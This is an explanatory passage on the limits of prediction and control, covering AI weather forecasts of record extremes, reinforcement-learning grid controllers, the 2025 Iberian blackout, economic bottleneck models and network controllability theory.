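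When a forecast began with a storm already stronger than any in their tropical training data, the versions trained without strong storms wrongly predicted that it would weaken. For Hurricane Lee in 2023, none of their forecasts went below a central pressure of 980 hectopascals (lower pressure means a stronger storm), while almost all those from the fully trained versions went below 970. Removing the same amount of data at random did not cause this error. The restricted versions were also just as accurate as the fully trained ones on everyday weather around the world, so the problem did not show up in their ordinary scores.

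Other versions were trained on data that lacked strong storms in only one ocean region. They still predicted that storms there would intensify, often to Category 5, so they must have learned from strong storms elsewhere. Deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics had not helped, as they have a different physical cause. A model can predict an event that is new to one place if it has learned from the same physical process in another.

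*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar weakness in newer models. A conventional model, which calculates the weather from physical equations, forecast record heat, cold and wind better than three AI models did. Zhang said in the University of Geneva's *AI falls short in predicting weather extremes* that AI models behave "as if they had an implicit ceiling".

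Two groups objected in October 2026 that this comparison was unfair. The three AI models give a single forecast and are trained to forecast the average of the possible outcomes. Suppose that tomorrow's high is equally likely to be 38 or 44 degrees, and the record is 42. The best average forecast is 41, which is 3 degrees too low if the high is 44. Anyone who looks only at record-breaking days will conclude that the model can't predict extremes, even if it forecasts the average perfectly. A better test would look at the probability a model gives to breaking the record.

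*Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares forecasts of heat records in 2022. Each system produced a set of possible forecasts, and a record counted as missed if the temperature was higher than in all of them. The European weather centre's physics-based system missed 39 to 45 per cent of records, while Google's WeatherNext 2 missed 9 to 17 per cent. A simple statistical correction reduced the physics-based system's misses to 9 to 16 per cent. But WeatherNext 2 still had the better Brier score, where lower is better, on records three days ahead. Its score was 24 per cent lower than the uncorrected physics-based system's, and the corrected system's was 14 per cent lower.

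*Beyond the record* (Van Velthoven, Decancq and colleagues, 2026) found a similar advantage for four AI models on heat and cold, though it shrank at longer forecast ranges. The AI models beat the physics-based system on heat records by 18 to 34 per cent two days ahead, and by 2 to 10 per cent ten days ahead. Results for wind were mixed, and the smallest AI model was 29 per cent worse two days ahead. For the most extreme heat, which had only 28 cases, the advantage came mostly from fewer false alarms, not from better forecasts of the records.

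The result also depends on which reconstruction of the weather researchers check forecasts against. They use reconstructions because thermometers don't cover every point on Earth. When Van Velthoven and colleagues switched to a different one, three of the four AI models generally lost their lead on heat that only just broke a record, though most regained it for more extreme heat. Wessel and colleagues confirmed their result with weather station measurements, which makes it more convincing. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) supports the objection in a different way. It recalibrated single-forecast models of both types using the same method, and the AI models then usually had more potential to predict records.

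These studies show that AI can sometimes forecast weather that breaks local records. They do not show that it can forecast weather with no precedent anywhere, because the models are trained on data from the whole globe, and weather that breaks a record in one place may be common in another.

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested recent models on 178 tropical cyclones. For about 90 per cent of the 2025 storms that they could compare, WeatherNext 2 gave a higher probability to the storm's actual positions than the European physics-based system did. But it still underestimated the strongest winds, and the physics-based system came closer. An emergency planner who relied on WeatherNext 2 might evacuate the right stretch of coast but prepare the shelters for too weak a storm.

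### Have newer methods solved the problem?

In weather forecasting, switching from single forecasts to probabilities has solved part of the problem of changing conditions. There are three newer approaches to shifts in human behaviour.

General-purpose time-series models apply the method behind language models to numbers. Chronos, which Amazon researchers released in 2024, rescales a series of past values and rounds each to one of about 4,000 levels. It then predicts the next level much as a language model predicts the next word. After training on many kinds of series, it can forecast an unfamiliar one from its recent history alone. The rescaling should help once a fall in demand fills most of that history, but it can't help on the first day of the fall. The Portuguese networks also worked from recent history and still struggled. One advantage of a general-purpose model over them is that its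 training may include many other series that suddenly fell.

A good score on the 2020 lockdowns would not show that this advantage is real, because a model released in 2025 may have trained on that data. A clean test needs data from after the model's training period that include an abrupt change in conditions. The versions of FourCastNet trained without strong storms show that a good average over ordinary months is not enough.

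The second approach is to retrain models on newer data, and the 2025 cyclones provided a test of it. Google first trained its two models on an older reconstruction of the weather, in which storms are too weak, and then on a newer one with stronger storms. Chalumeau and colleagues found that the models' winds and pressures remained closer to the older data than to the newer. They caution that this does not prove the early training was the cause, but it is consistent with the New York result, where adding new data did not guarantee better forecasts.

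Language models that read the news could, in principle, react to a lockdown when a government announces it, before demand falls. The best bots now roughly match human experts in Metaculus's live tournaments. But predicting how far a lockdown will cut demand requires a causal forecast, and is harder than knowing that a lockdown is coming. Knowing the odds also doesn't guarantee a sensible response, as the over-ordering in Joo and colleagues' typhoon game showed.

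A language model may be more useful for finding a precedent. In the lockdown studies, people noticed that France was about to resemble Italy and that weekdays now resembled weekends, and these comparisons improved forecasts before much new data had arrived. A model trained on a lot of history could suggest many more comparisons, and a filter could then correct the ones that turned out wrong. Forecasters in the first country to face a new situation, as Italy was in Europe, have no neighbour to copy and must learn from their own errors.

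## Automated control of power grids and the 2025 Iberian blackout

On 28 April 2025 the grids of Spain and Portugal collapsed in about 90 seconds, and some 55 million people lost electricity. Yet a power grid should be one of the easiest large systems to steer, because engineers know its physics, can measure its state quickly and have the clear goal of supplying everyone without overloading equipment.

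### Frequency, voltage and the N-1 rule

Grids store very little energy, so generation has to match demand at every moment. In Europe, the generators in conventional power stations turn in step and produce current that completes 50 cycles a second. When demand exceeds supply, the generators slow down and the frequency falls. Operators forecast demand so that enough plants are ready, and automatic controls correct the remaining imbalance by responding to changes in frequency. If the frequency falls too far, these controls disconnect some customers to save the rest of the grid.

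Voltage also has to stay within limits, but it varies from place to place. It depends on reactive power, which *The 2025 Iberian Blackout* (Bialek, 2026) explains for non-specialists. Coils and capacitors store energy during part of each AC cycle and return it during another, so energy flows back and forth without doing useful work. Reactive power measures this flow. By convention, coils absorb reactive power and capacitors produce it. Too much reactive power in an area raises the voltage there, and too little lowers it.

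Reactive power does not travel well. The amount that reaches the far end of a line is roughly

Q = V × (voltage difference between the two ends) / X,

where V is the voltage at the far end and X, the line's reactance, grows in proportion to its length. The voltage difference has to stay small, and doubling the distance halves the amount that a given difference can deliver. Operators therefore need equipment for controlling voltage in every part of the grid.

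Power lines both produce and absorb reactive power. Suppose a line always produces 60 units and absorbs 80 at full load, for a net absorption of 20. Absorption is proportional to the square of the current, so at half the current the line absorbs only 20 units and produces a net 40. This is why voltage tends to rise when lines are lightly loaded.

Grid operators also follow the N-1 rule, which requires the grid to survive the loss of any one element, such as a line, a transformer or a power plant. Suppose two lines supply a town and each can carry 100 megawatts (MW). The rule limits their combined load to 100 MW, because if one line fails, the other has to carry all of it. Operators check this by removing each element in turn from a computer model and recalculating the flows. Checking every combination of failures would take far longer, since a grid with 5,000 elements has about 12.5 million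 pairs alone.

### Training an AI to run a grid

An AI controller can learn to run a power grid through reinforcement learning, the same kind of trial-and-error training that cut costs in the Beer Game. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) trains a controller this way in a simulator called Grid2Op. At each step, a neural network receives the load on every line, the output of every generator, the demand, and the layout of the grid. It then chooses an action, and the simulator calculates the result. The network receives a reward for keeping the grid running and a penalty if lines overload or the grid collapses. Training makes it more likely to choose actions that raise the total reward.

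A penalty discourages dangerous actions but does not rule them out. Suppose the controller loses 1,000 points for a collapse and estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that an action will cause one. The expected penalty is 0.1 points, so the controller will take the action if doing so gains 1 point. If the true chance is 1 in 100, the expected penalty is 10 points and the action is a mistake. The controller is most likely to misjudge the chance in rare emergencies, because its training included few of them.

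Malik therefore placed a separate program, called a safety shield, between the controller and the grid. The shield simulates each proposed action one step ahead and allows it only if no line would exceed 98 per cent of its capacity. Otherwise, the controller does nothing. The shield does not learn, so it applies the same rule however badly the controller was trained.

The table shows tests of up to 200 steps on a small grid in which a line failed at the start. In the two-level version, one layer proposes changes to the grid and another carries them out.

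| Controller | Average steps survived | Average peak line load | Actions blocked per test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-level, no shield | 50 | 121% | 0 |
| Single-level with shield | 158 | 114% | 23.6 |
| Two-level with shield | 200 | 85% | 0.25 |

The shield more than tripled the single-level controller's survival time, but lines still overloaded. A shield can block a harmful action, but blocking it does not relieve an overload the failure has already caused.

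Malik also tested the controllers, without retraining them, on a simulated grid with 118 nodes. The full system survived all 200 steps, but so did the single-level controller without a shield, and their peak loads were almost the same (87 and 88 per cent). The test was therefore not hard enough to show whether the shield helps on unfamiliar grids. The controllers could also only disconnect a line or leave the grid alone. The paper looks unfinished, as its text includes a note about replacing placeholder charts.

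In the Learning to Run a Power Network competitions, AI agents try to keep simulated grids running. According to Malik, the contests have shown that trained agents can do well in normal conditions, but existing agents often fail in rare emergencies or on grids they have not seen.

### What utilities use AI for

Forecasting is the best-documented everyday use of statistical learning on grids, as with the demand models that EDF had to repair during the French lockdown. *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis* (Ergür, Lindberg and Miller, 2026) also lists work on forecasting wind and solar output, detecting faults, judging whether a grid is stable, and estimating its state from incomplete measurements. An engineer can check a forecast or a fault warning before acting on it, so mistakes in these tasks usually do less harm than mistakes in direct control.

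Researchers have also applied reinforcement learning to controlling voltage, frequency and energy storage. Ergür and colleagues name three obstacles to using it on real grids: strict safety limits, the large number of trials it needs, and the need to handle rare emergencies. These obstacles compound because a controller has to cause blackouts to learn about them. It can do this only in a simulator, so it inherits the simulator's errors. Malik's shield is also vulnerable to modelling errors, because it needs a fast and accurate model of the grid to test each action.

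An AI controller would also have to improve on automatic equipment that already works well. For example, a regulator on each conventional generator continuously adjusts the reactive power that the generator produces or absorbs, without needing a forecast.

### The blackout of 28 April 2025

ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators, set up a panel of 49 experts to investigate the blackout. Shortly after noon on the day of the blackout, power and voltage on the Iberian grid began to swing back and forth. Bialek explains that the controls of a renewable plant caused the first set of swings. The second was a familiar type in which generators in Spain and Portugal swing against those in eastern Europe. Operators calmed the swings by reducing exports to France and reconnecting ten power lines. But both measures also reduced the load on many lines, which raised the voltage.

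The table combines timings from ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026) with details from Bialek.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:03 to 12:22 | Two periods of swings; operators calm them |
| 12:32:00 | Swings have stopped and voltage is within limits |
| 12:32:00 to 12:32:57 | Large renewable plants reduce output by about 500 MW; smaller ones disconnect |
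| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada disconnects, with a loss of 355 MW |
| 12:33:16 | Solar plants near Badajoz disconnect, with a loss of 727 MW |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | Wind and solar plants in five provinces disconnect, with a loss of 928 MW |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal fall out of step with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:20 to 12:33:21 | Lines to Morocco and the main lines to France disconnect |
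| 12:33:24 | The last link to France disconnects |

The three large losses totalled 2,010 MW in about 20 seconds, or roughly 8 per cent of Spanish demand at the time. The grid might have coped if the shortage had been the only problem, but each disconnection also raised the voltage. The plants stopped absorbing reactive power when they disconnected, and the lines that had carried their output absorbed less because they were more lightly loaded. The higher voltage then caused more plants to disconnect.

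The automatic defences worked as designed but could not stop the collapse. They responded to the falling frequency by disconnecting customers, which reduced the load on the lines and raised the voltage further. Bialek notes that the grid would have collapsed even without the disconnections. They still show how feedback control can make a problem worse when it responds to the wrong measurement.

Portugal had its power back within 12 hours and Spain within 16.

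### Why nothing stopped the rise in voltage

The panel found no single cause. Spain allowed its 400-kilovolt (kV) network to reach 435 kV, compared with 420 kV in Portugal and most of Europe. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* explains that generators had to stay connected only up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. The grid could therefore be within its voltage limit while power plants were about to disconnect.

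Spanish rules also made renewable plants absorb reactive power in a fixed proportion to their output, whatever the voltage. In *The Iberian Blackout*, Albustami and Taha (2025) calculate that, at a typical proportion of about 0.2 units of reactive power per megawatt, large plants absorbed about 100 units less when they reduced their output by 500 MW, just as the grid needed them to absorb more. A plant that controls voltage would have absorbed more as the voltage rose. Portugal already required voltage control from renewable plants above 1 MW, and no plants disconnected there until the Spanish voltage was out of control.

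Conventional power stations should have provided this feedback, but only ten were available, fewer than usual. Another had become unavailable after a fire, and its replacement did not start in time. Several of the running stations absorbed less reactive power than the operator had asked for, and Spanish rules imposed no financial penalty for this.

Operators also had large coils, called shunt reactors, that lower the voltage by absorbing reactive power. About 58 per cent of Spain's reactor capacity was in use at 12:32. Staff had to switch the rest on by hand and did not have time. In France, about half of the reactors can switch on automatically.

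Many plants disconnected earlier than the rules allowed because their owners had set the protection equipment too cautiously. These settings protect the owner's plant, so the owner may see little reason to wait before disconnecting. Small generators, mostly rooftop solar panels, also disconnected as the voltage rose, and neither national nor local grid operators could monitor most of them.

The companies involved disagree about who was at fault. *The SO presents its report* (2025), from the Spanish grid operator Red Eléctrica, blames power plants that disconnected wrongly or did not control voltage as required. EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), funded by the power companies Iberdrola and Endesa, highlights more than 100 manual switching actions by the grid operator that morning. Both sides have an interest in the answer, and the panel's findings support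 part of each account. In April 2026 the Spanish competition regulator opened investigations into the grid operator and the power companies, and Bialek wrote in August that the results were not yet known.

UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's conclusion that Spain and Portugal would have fallen out of step with Europe's grid even with much more inertia, the resistance of heavy rotating generators to sudden changes in frequency. The panel was testing an explanation from some commentators, who blamed renewable energy itself because solar panels and most wind turbines lack these generators.

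### Had the calculations shown that the grid was secure?

The grid appears to have been secure under the N-1 rule. Power Peak Digest's *Spain-Portugal blackout 2025* (2025) reports that regional coordination centres found no violations of the rule in their planning checks. The trade publication Digital Substation reports that the grid operators' joint calculations still showed the system to be secure on the morning of the blackout.

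These results were misleading partly because the calculations relied on false assumptions about the power plants. Red Eléctrica acknowledges that its daily calculations always assumed that every plant followed the rules. Even if its physics is perfect, a model that assumes plants will absorb the required reactive power and stay connected up to 435 kV will not predict what happens when they do neither.

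The usual checks also leave out much of what happened. Albustami and Taha explain that these checks calculate where flows and voltages will settle after a failure and compare the main network's voltages with its limits. But the equipment near Granada disconnected because of high voltage on the 220 kV side of a transformer, while the main network there was at 417.9 kV, well within its limits. The checks do not track how quickly voltage rises. Near Granada it rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, and even after the event the panel's models of this type could reproduce only 3 to 4 kV of the increase.

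Red Eléctrica argues that the events "far exceeded the N-1 safety criterion". That is true if we count the failures, but they were not independent, because each one made the next more likely. A rule about single failures therefore gives little protection unless the check also covers what the first failure will set off.

### What better prediction could have changed

The panel did not list AI among the causes, and better prediction could have addressed only some of them. It could have helped most before 12:32. The second set of swings ended at 12:22, so operators had about ten minutes to connect more reactors if they had known how little voltage margin remained. EPRI notes that control rooms typically have tools that simulate possible failures every five or ten minutes, and that operators can respond before a failure occurs if they switch equipment quickly. When EPRI wrote this, no public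 report had identified which tools the Spanish control room had. A faster model, perhaps a neural network trained to imitate a full simulation, could have shown operators that calming the swings was using up the margin.

Albustami and Taha built a tool for this purpose, though it uses simplified equations instead of machine learning. For each possible event, it estimates the voltage at the equipment that would disconnect a plant, and whether controls could respond in time. They tested it on four standard simulated grids and an artificial one with 2,000 nodes. It flagged every event that led to further disconnections within the period it covered, and no plant it declared safe then disconnected. These are good results, but none of the simulated grids was Spain's, and Albustami and Taha ran most of the tests on the 2,000-node grid after they knew how the real blackout had unfolded.

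The sudden fall in renewable output may also have been partly predictable. EPRI found that some renewable plants reduced output quickly that morning when electricity prices fell below zero. A model that had learned this pattern could have warned operators before the next price change. But the panel could not explain some of the smaller losses in the last minute after months of investigation, so it would be optimistic to assume a model could have predicted them.

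Addressing other causes required better measurement. According to pv magazine, operators could not see in real time how far the reactive power from plants fell short of what the grid needed. They also lacked data on rooftop solar panels and accurate records of protection settings. Albustami and Taha's tool can mark a plant as uncertain when its settings are missing, which is better than assuming the plant is safe, but it cannot supply the settings. Such data can also be hard to collect. Modern Power Systems reports that five months after the blackout, the panel was still waiting for some information from Spanish companies.

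In the final 38 seconds, a perfect forecast would have helped little without faster equipment. The panel concluded that manual control was too slow by then, and that only devices that adjust voltage automatically could have limited the voltage rise. An AI controller could have reacted in time only if it could operate such devices. It would also have needed a safety check that covered voltage. Malik's shield checks line loads but not voltage, so it would probably have approved reconnecting the ten lines, which reduced the load on the others.

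New rules could remove much of the need for prediction. In one of Albustami and Taha's simulations, making renewable plants control voltage prevented every plant disconnection, though the model differs too much from the Spanish grid to prove that this would have prevented the real blackout. The comparison with Portugal also suggests that such control helps, but Portugal had a lower voltage limit too, which may explain part of the difference. Spain began to authorise renewable plants to control voltage in October 2025. The panel also recommended automatic reactors, a wider voltage margin and checks on protection settings. ENTSO-E describes the solutions as "already technologically deployable", so adopting them doesn't require better AI.

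Grids may become harder to predict. Solar panels, batteries and most wind turbines connect through inverters, electronic devices whose behaviour depends on software as well as physics. Bialek writes that engineers understand a single inverter well but not what happens when thousands share a grid. In northern Scotland in 2021, for example, voltage swings appeared and disappeared for no apparent reason. But engineers have been too pessimistic about these changes in the past. Around 2010 they generally agreed that wind and solar could not exceed 20 to 25 per cent of a grid's supply without serious problems, but Ireland's limit is now 80 per cent.

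## How economic models measure the importance of a bottleneck

A bottleneck is a route, supplier, input or facility that many others depend on and cannot quickly replace. Electricity is one example, as the Iberian blackout showed. Yet American electricity producers' sales equal only about 4 per cent of GDP, roughly the same as those of one giant retail chain, according to *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019). Losing the electricity would do far more damage than losing the shops, so a planner cannot judge a bottleneck's importance from sales alone.

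Economists start from sales because of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. In an efficient economy, a small change in one producer's productivity has this effect:

percentage change in output = (producer's sales / GDP) × percentage change in productivity.

If a producer's sales are worth 2 per cent of GDP and its productivity falls by 1 per cent, total output falls by 0.02 per cent. The theorem holds because a price in such an economy equals the value of the last unit to its users. Losing one unit therefore costs the economy about the price of that unit, and the loss can be calculated without knowing who supplies whom.

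Baqaee and Farhi point out that Hulten's theorem is accurate only for small shocks. A town that loses 1 per cent of its electricity can switch off its shop signs. If it loses 30 per cent, it also has to switch off freezers and factory machines. Each lost unit does more damage than the one before, but economists who apply the theorem value every unit at the original price.

### Why substitution matters more than size

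The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily producers can replace an input. If the input's price rises by 1 per cent relative to other inputs, producers use about σ per cent less of it relative to the others. Suppose an input accounts for a share s of all spending, its supply falls to a fraction g of the usual amount, and the supply of everything else stays the same. If the elasticity is constant, output falls to this fraction of its former level:

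[s × g^((σ − 1)/σ) + 1 − s]^(σ/(σ − 1)).

For an input with a 2 per cent share, a cut of 30 per cent and an elasticity of 0.1, g is 0.7 and the first exponent is −9, so g^(−9) is about 24.8. The bracket is then 0.02 × 24.8 + 0.98 = 1.476. Raising this to the power −1/9 gives 0.958, so output falls by 4.2 per cent. The table shows the loss of output for other cases with the same 2 per cent share.

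| Cut in the input | Elasticity of 1 | Elasticity of 0.1 | No substitution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.06% | 0.07% | 3% |
| 10% | 0.2% | 0.3% | 10% |
| 30% | 0.7% | 4.2% | 30% |
| 50% | 1.4% | 24% | 50% |

Hulten's theorem predicts a loss of 0.06 per cent for the 3 per cent cut, which is nearly right for the first two columns. For the 30 per cent cut it predicts 0.6 per cent, which is only a seventh of the loss when the elasticity is 0.1. In that case the input's price rises about 23-fold and its share of spending goes from 2 to 34 per cent, so the original share is no longer a useful guide to the loss. If no substitution is possible, the share does not matter, and losing 30 per cent of an input worth a thousandth of GDP would reduce output by 30 per cent.

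When Baqaee and Farhi applied the same reasoning to the oil shocks of the 1970s, allowing for the rise in oil's share of spending increased the estimated loss from 0.23 to 0.61 per cent of world output. They also argue that the theorem tends to understate the damage when a whole industry is hit, because producers can rarely replace one industry's product with another's. It tends to overstate the damage from losing a single firm, since customers can often switch to another in the same industry.

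Several shocks at once may do more damage than the sum of their separate effects. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance* (2026) describes Nakano and Nishimura's finding that harmful shocks to different sectors reinforce one another when inputs are hard to replace, while beneficial ones partly offset each other.

Substitution also becomes easier with time, so a bottleneck may matter much less after two years than in the first week. A glassmaker probably can't switch a furnace from gas to oil overnight, but might do it within months. *Rigidity and default in production networks* (2026) models an economy in which firms cannot adjust immediately and some default on their debts. A failure in one sector can then cost more than the theorem predicts, but the theorem holds again once the economy has fully adjusted.

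### The dispute over Russian gas

Germany provided a rare test of these models in 2022. Russia supplied about 55 per cent of its gas, and Germany had no terminal for importing liquefied gas by ship. On 7 March, less than two weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, Bachmann and colleagues published a causal forecast of what would happen if the Russian gas stopped. They expected output to be 1 to 3 per cent lower over the following year than it would have been with the gas.

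Studies financed by trade unions and business associations predicted losses of 6 to 12 per cent. Many critics feared a cascade in which less gas would mean less glass, then fewer bottles, then less medicine. Chancellor Olaf Scholz called it "irresponsible" to rely on mathematical models that did not really work. *The Power of Substitution* (Moll, Schularick and Zachmann, 2023) recounts the dispute and compares the forecasts with what happened.

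Bachmann and colleagues had a shortcut for estimating the loss. They multiplied the size of the cut, measured as a logarithm, by the average of gas's share of spending before and after it. Gas imports made up about 1.2 per cent of national spending. If imports fell by 30 per cent and the share quadrupled to 4.8 per cent, the average share would be 3 per cent, and the loss would be

0.03 × ln(1/0.7) = 0.011, or about 1 per cent.

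The new share was a guess, because nobody could observe it in advance. A larger rise in the share would have meant gas was harder to replace and the loss was greater.

They also argued that an economy can replace an input more easily than a single factory can. Even if German factories could not make ammonia with less gas, their customers could import ammonia from a country with plenty of gas. The factories would lose business, but the cascade would stop there. Industry leaders who said they could not do without gas may therefore have been right about their own plants but overestimated the effect on the country.

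Russia cut gas supplies sharply from June 2022 and stopped the main pipeline flow at the end of August. Germany bought more gas from elsewhere and used about 20 per cent less between July 2022 and March 2023 than in previous years. Industry cut its use by 26 per cent and households by 17 per cent. Output in some energy-intensive industries, such as chemicals and glass, fell by up to 20 per cent, but industrial production as a whole declined only slightly. GDP shrank by 0.4 per cent in the last quarter of 2022 and then stagnated. Moll and colleagues found no evidence of a substantial cascade.

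This is strong evidence against the most pessimistic forecasts. If the cut-off had reduced output by 12 per cent, GDP would have had to grow by about 12 per cent without it, which nobody thinks plausible. The evidence can't show whether the loss was 1 per cent or 3, because nobody observed what German output would have been with the gas. Moll and colleagues had also helped to make the forecast they were judging.

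The cut-off also came later than in the original forecast, which gave Germany five more months to fill its gas stores. Moll and colleagues calculate that, if people had used the same amount of gas, an immediate stop would have left the stores about 25 per cent full at the end of the winter, instead of 65 per cent. In *Discussion of The Power of Substitution*, Hassan (2023) agrees that the forecast was right but stresses that good policy was essential. The models assume that high prices still give people a reason to use less gas, and a government that held prices down could have removed that reason.

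One country's experience with gas shows that planners may greatly overestimate an input's importance if they ask only the directly affected firms how much they depend on it. It does not establish the elasticity for other inputs, such as rare earths or advanced chips.

### Looking for critical firms

Judging whether one small firm is critical requires data on individual firms, which a table of industries doesn't contain. *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks* (Diem, Borsos and colleagues, 2021) uses Hungarian sales-tax records to map who sold to whom among 91,595 firms in 2017. For each firm, it simulates what would happen if that firm stopped working. The firm's customers lose an input and its suppliers lose a buyer, so both may produce less, which affects their own customers and suppliers, and so on. The firm's Economic Systemic Risk Index (ESRI)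 is the share of national output affected by the time the losses stop spreading.

Suppose a factory makes 1 per cent of a country's output and buys an essential part from a workshop that makes 0.01 per cent. If no other firm can supply the part, the workshop's index is at least 1.01 per cent, about 100 times its share of output. If the part were not essential, the factory would lose only some of its output, and the index would be lower.

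Diem and colleagues found that the failure of any one of 32 firms would put about 23 per cent of output at risk, while 99.8 per cent of firms each put less than 1 per cent at risk. The 32 firms had nearly the same score because about two thirds of them depended on one another and the others supplied that group. If any firm in the group failed, the rest of the group stopped too. Size did not predict which firms were among the 32, and some were very small.

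These results depend heavily on assumptions about substitution. The researchers guessed which inputs were essential from each firm's industry. When they treated every input as essential, 66 firms each put about 42 per cent of output at risk, but the group of extremely risky firms disappeared when they treated none as essential. The simulation also kept trading relationships fixed, although real firms look for new suppliers. Of the 32 riskiest firms in 2016, 12 were no longer in the group a year later, so more than a third of a planner's list from 2016 would have been out of date.

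The map also left out imports and exports, so it could not show a foreign supplier on which many Hungarian firms relied. It could miss smaller sales too, because firms in 2017 had to report only sales on which the tax exceeded 1 million forints (about $3,500), according to *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025).

Leaving small sales out of a map of an economy makes the economy look more fragile than it is. A firm that buys 95 per cent of its steel from one supplier and 5 per cent from another has an alternative if the first fails, but a map that omits the smaller supplier doesn't show it. Bhattathiripad and Veetil (2025), in *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks*, measured this error using an artificial network of 6.46 million American firms, which they generated from public data on industries and firm sizes. Deleting every link worth less than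 1 per cent of a buyer's spending nearly doubled the average loss from the failure of one of the riskiest firms. Maps with too few firms also overstated the risk, because they divided the whole economy among fewer businesses.

Bhattathiripad and Veetil then varied how easily firms could replace inputs while keeping each network the same. The table shows the average loss of output when one of the riskiest 0.1 per cent of firms fails.

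| Economy | With substitution | Without substitution |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| United Kingdom | 0.25% | 18% |
| Japan | 0.16% | 48% |
| Finland | 0.95% | 98% |

They conclude that substitution matters more than the pattern of links, which agrees with the single-input example and the German experience. However, the links in these networks came from a statistical model, so the results can suggest how concentrated the risk is but not which real firms carry it.

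Other attempts to fill in missing links have also produced inaccurate estimates of risk. In *Industry Aware Firm Level Network Reconstruction* (2026), the average risk index in the reconstructed Hungarian networks was about 17 times the average in the observed network. *Inferring firm-level supply chain networks with realistic systemic risk* (2024) found that most of the methods it tested overestimated the risk of every firm, though one came much closer.

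Some evidence points towards fragility. *Supply Network Formation and Fragility* (2020) shows in theory that supply networks can be severely fragile even when firms choose to have several suppliers. *ESRIcascade.jl* (Devetak and Klimek, 2026) cites an estimate that Japan's 2011 earthquake caused undamaged firms to lose output worth 2.3 per cent of GDP, more than 100 times the direct losses.

Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. Devetak and Klimek's software calculates the index for every firm in an artificial economy of 100,000 firms in 7 minutes, compared with 16 hours for earlier software. This makes it practical to try thousands of assumptions. But users can't learn from the software which assumptions are right, because often only the firms that use a part know who else could supply it.

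### How many nodes does a controller need?

The power to cause damage is not the same as the power to steer. Closing a bottleneck can reduce output, but a planner may want to move many parts of a society in different directions. Liu, Slotine and Barabási studied a mathematical version of this problem in *Controllability of complex networks* (2011). They treated a network as a set of nodes, such as people or power stations, whose states change according to

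dx/dt = Ax + Bu.

Here x lists the states of the nodes, A records how strongly each node affects the others, u lists the controller's signals, and B records which nodes receive them. A network is controllable if some set of signals can move it from any state to any other in finite time. Driver nodes are the nodes that need their own signal.

Liu and colleagues count the nodes that need their own signal by finding the largest possible set of links in which no two links start at the same node and no two end at the same node. Any node without one of these links pointing at it needs its own signal. In a chain A → B → C → D, the set contains all three links, so only A needs a signal. If A instead points directly at B, C and D, the set can contain only one link, because all three start at A. A and two of the other nodes then need signals.

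A central bank that sets one interest rate for three regions has a similar problem, because it cannot stimulate one region while restraining another.

A computer can solve this matching problem quickly even for large networks. Liu and colleagues found that a controller would need to send signals to about 80 per cent of the nodes in networks of genes, 33 per cent in a power grid and 20 per cent in a mobile-phone network. In a network of 77 people at a manufacturing company, one person was enough. The nodes that need signals, called driver nodes, were usually not the ones with the most links.

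These numbers depend on the unrealistic assumption that nodes stay wherever the last push left them, as Shalizi explains in the critique *Q: Is control controlled by its need to control?* (2011). Real nodes usually change by themselves, as when people's opinions drifted back in the months after an AI had persuaded them. Cowan and colleagues added such changes to the model and found that one signal was enough to control a network of any shape. But Shalizi notes that this means only that a suitable signal exists, not that anyone could apply it.

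### The effort of control

Return to the central bank, with only two regions. Suppose that without further stimulus, activity in one region returns to normal at a rate of 1.0 per year and in the other at 1.1. The bank can now exploit the difference in timing to move them in opposite directions, so the system is controllable with one interest rate. Liu and Barabási (2015), in *Control Principles of Complex Networks*, describe the usual measure of effort, called control energy, which is the square of the signal's strength added up over time. If the rate affects both regions equally and the bank has unlimited time, the least effort needed is:

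| Target | Control energy |
|---|---|
| Both regions one unit above normal | 4.2 |
| One region one unit above, the other one unit below | 3,700 |

Moving the regions apart takes almost 900 times as much energy as moving them together. The bank would have to change interest rates by about 30 times as much, and real firms and households would not keep responding the same way to such extreme rates.

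The problem gets worse in larger networks. *Spectrum of Controlling and Observing Complex Networks* (2015) finds that the energy needed for the hardest change grows roughly as e^(N/D), where N is the number of nodes and D the number of driver nodes. In a network of 1,000 nodes, reducing the drivers from 100 to 50 would multiply this energy by about 22,000. The paper compares the formula with calculations for real networks, including a power grid and a network of linked companies.

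The survey *Sparsity in control problems* (2026) describes one exception, a ring of nodes that influence their neighbours much more strongly in one direction than in the other. A controller can steer such a ring from one node, and the energy needed does not grow with the size of the ring. But the survey also gives conditions under which the energy grows exponentially with the size of the network if the number of driver nodes stays fixed. One is that even the most distant nodes are only a few links apart, as people in social networks often are.

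The calculations also assume that the controller knows the network. According to Liu and Barabási, this requires an accurate map of the links, the rules by which each node changes, and the exact strength of each effect. For most complex systems, at least one of these is missing. Most of the theory assumes that doubling a signal doubles its effect. *Flatness-based control of nonlinear complex networks* (2026) notes that when this is false, finding the driver nodes does not guarantee that a controller can find usable signals. The equations also leave out people who notice the controller and resist.

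Full controllability means being able to put every node in a network in any chosen state. A planner who wants to control only some of the nodes would face a much easier problem. *Energy Scaling with Control Distance in Complex Networks* (2018) reports that the expected energy needed for control rises exponentially with the number of nodes whose final state the controller wants to choose. Steering a few prices or officials could therefore take a tiny fraction of the effort needed to steer a whole economy.

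## What happened when states restricted a bottleneck

In theory, closing a bottleneck is much easier than using one to steer a society. Three recent cases offer some practical evidence: Iran's closure of the Strait of Hormuz in 2026, China's controls on rare-earth exports in 2025, and American controls on advanced chips since 2022. For each, we need to know what the state restricted, what forecasters expected, how much damage followed and what the state gained.

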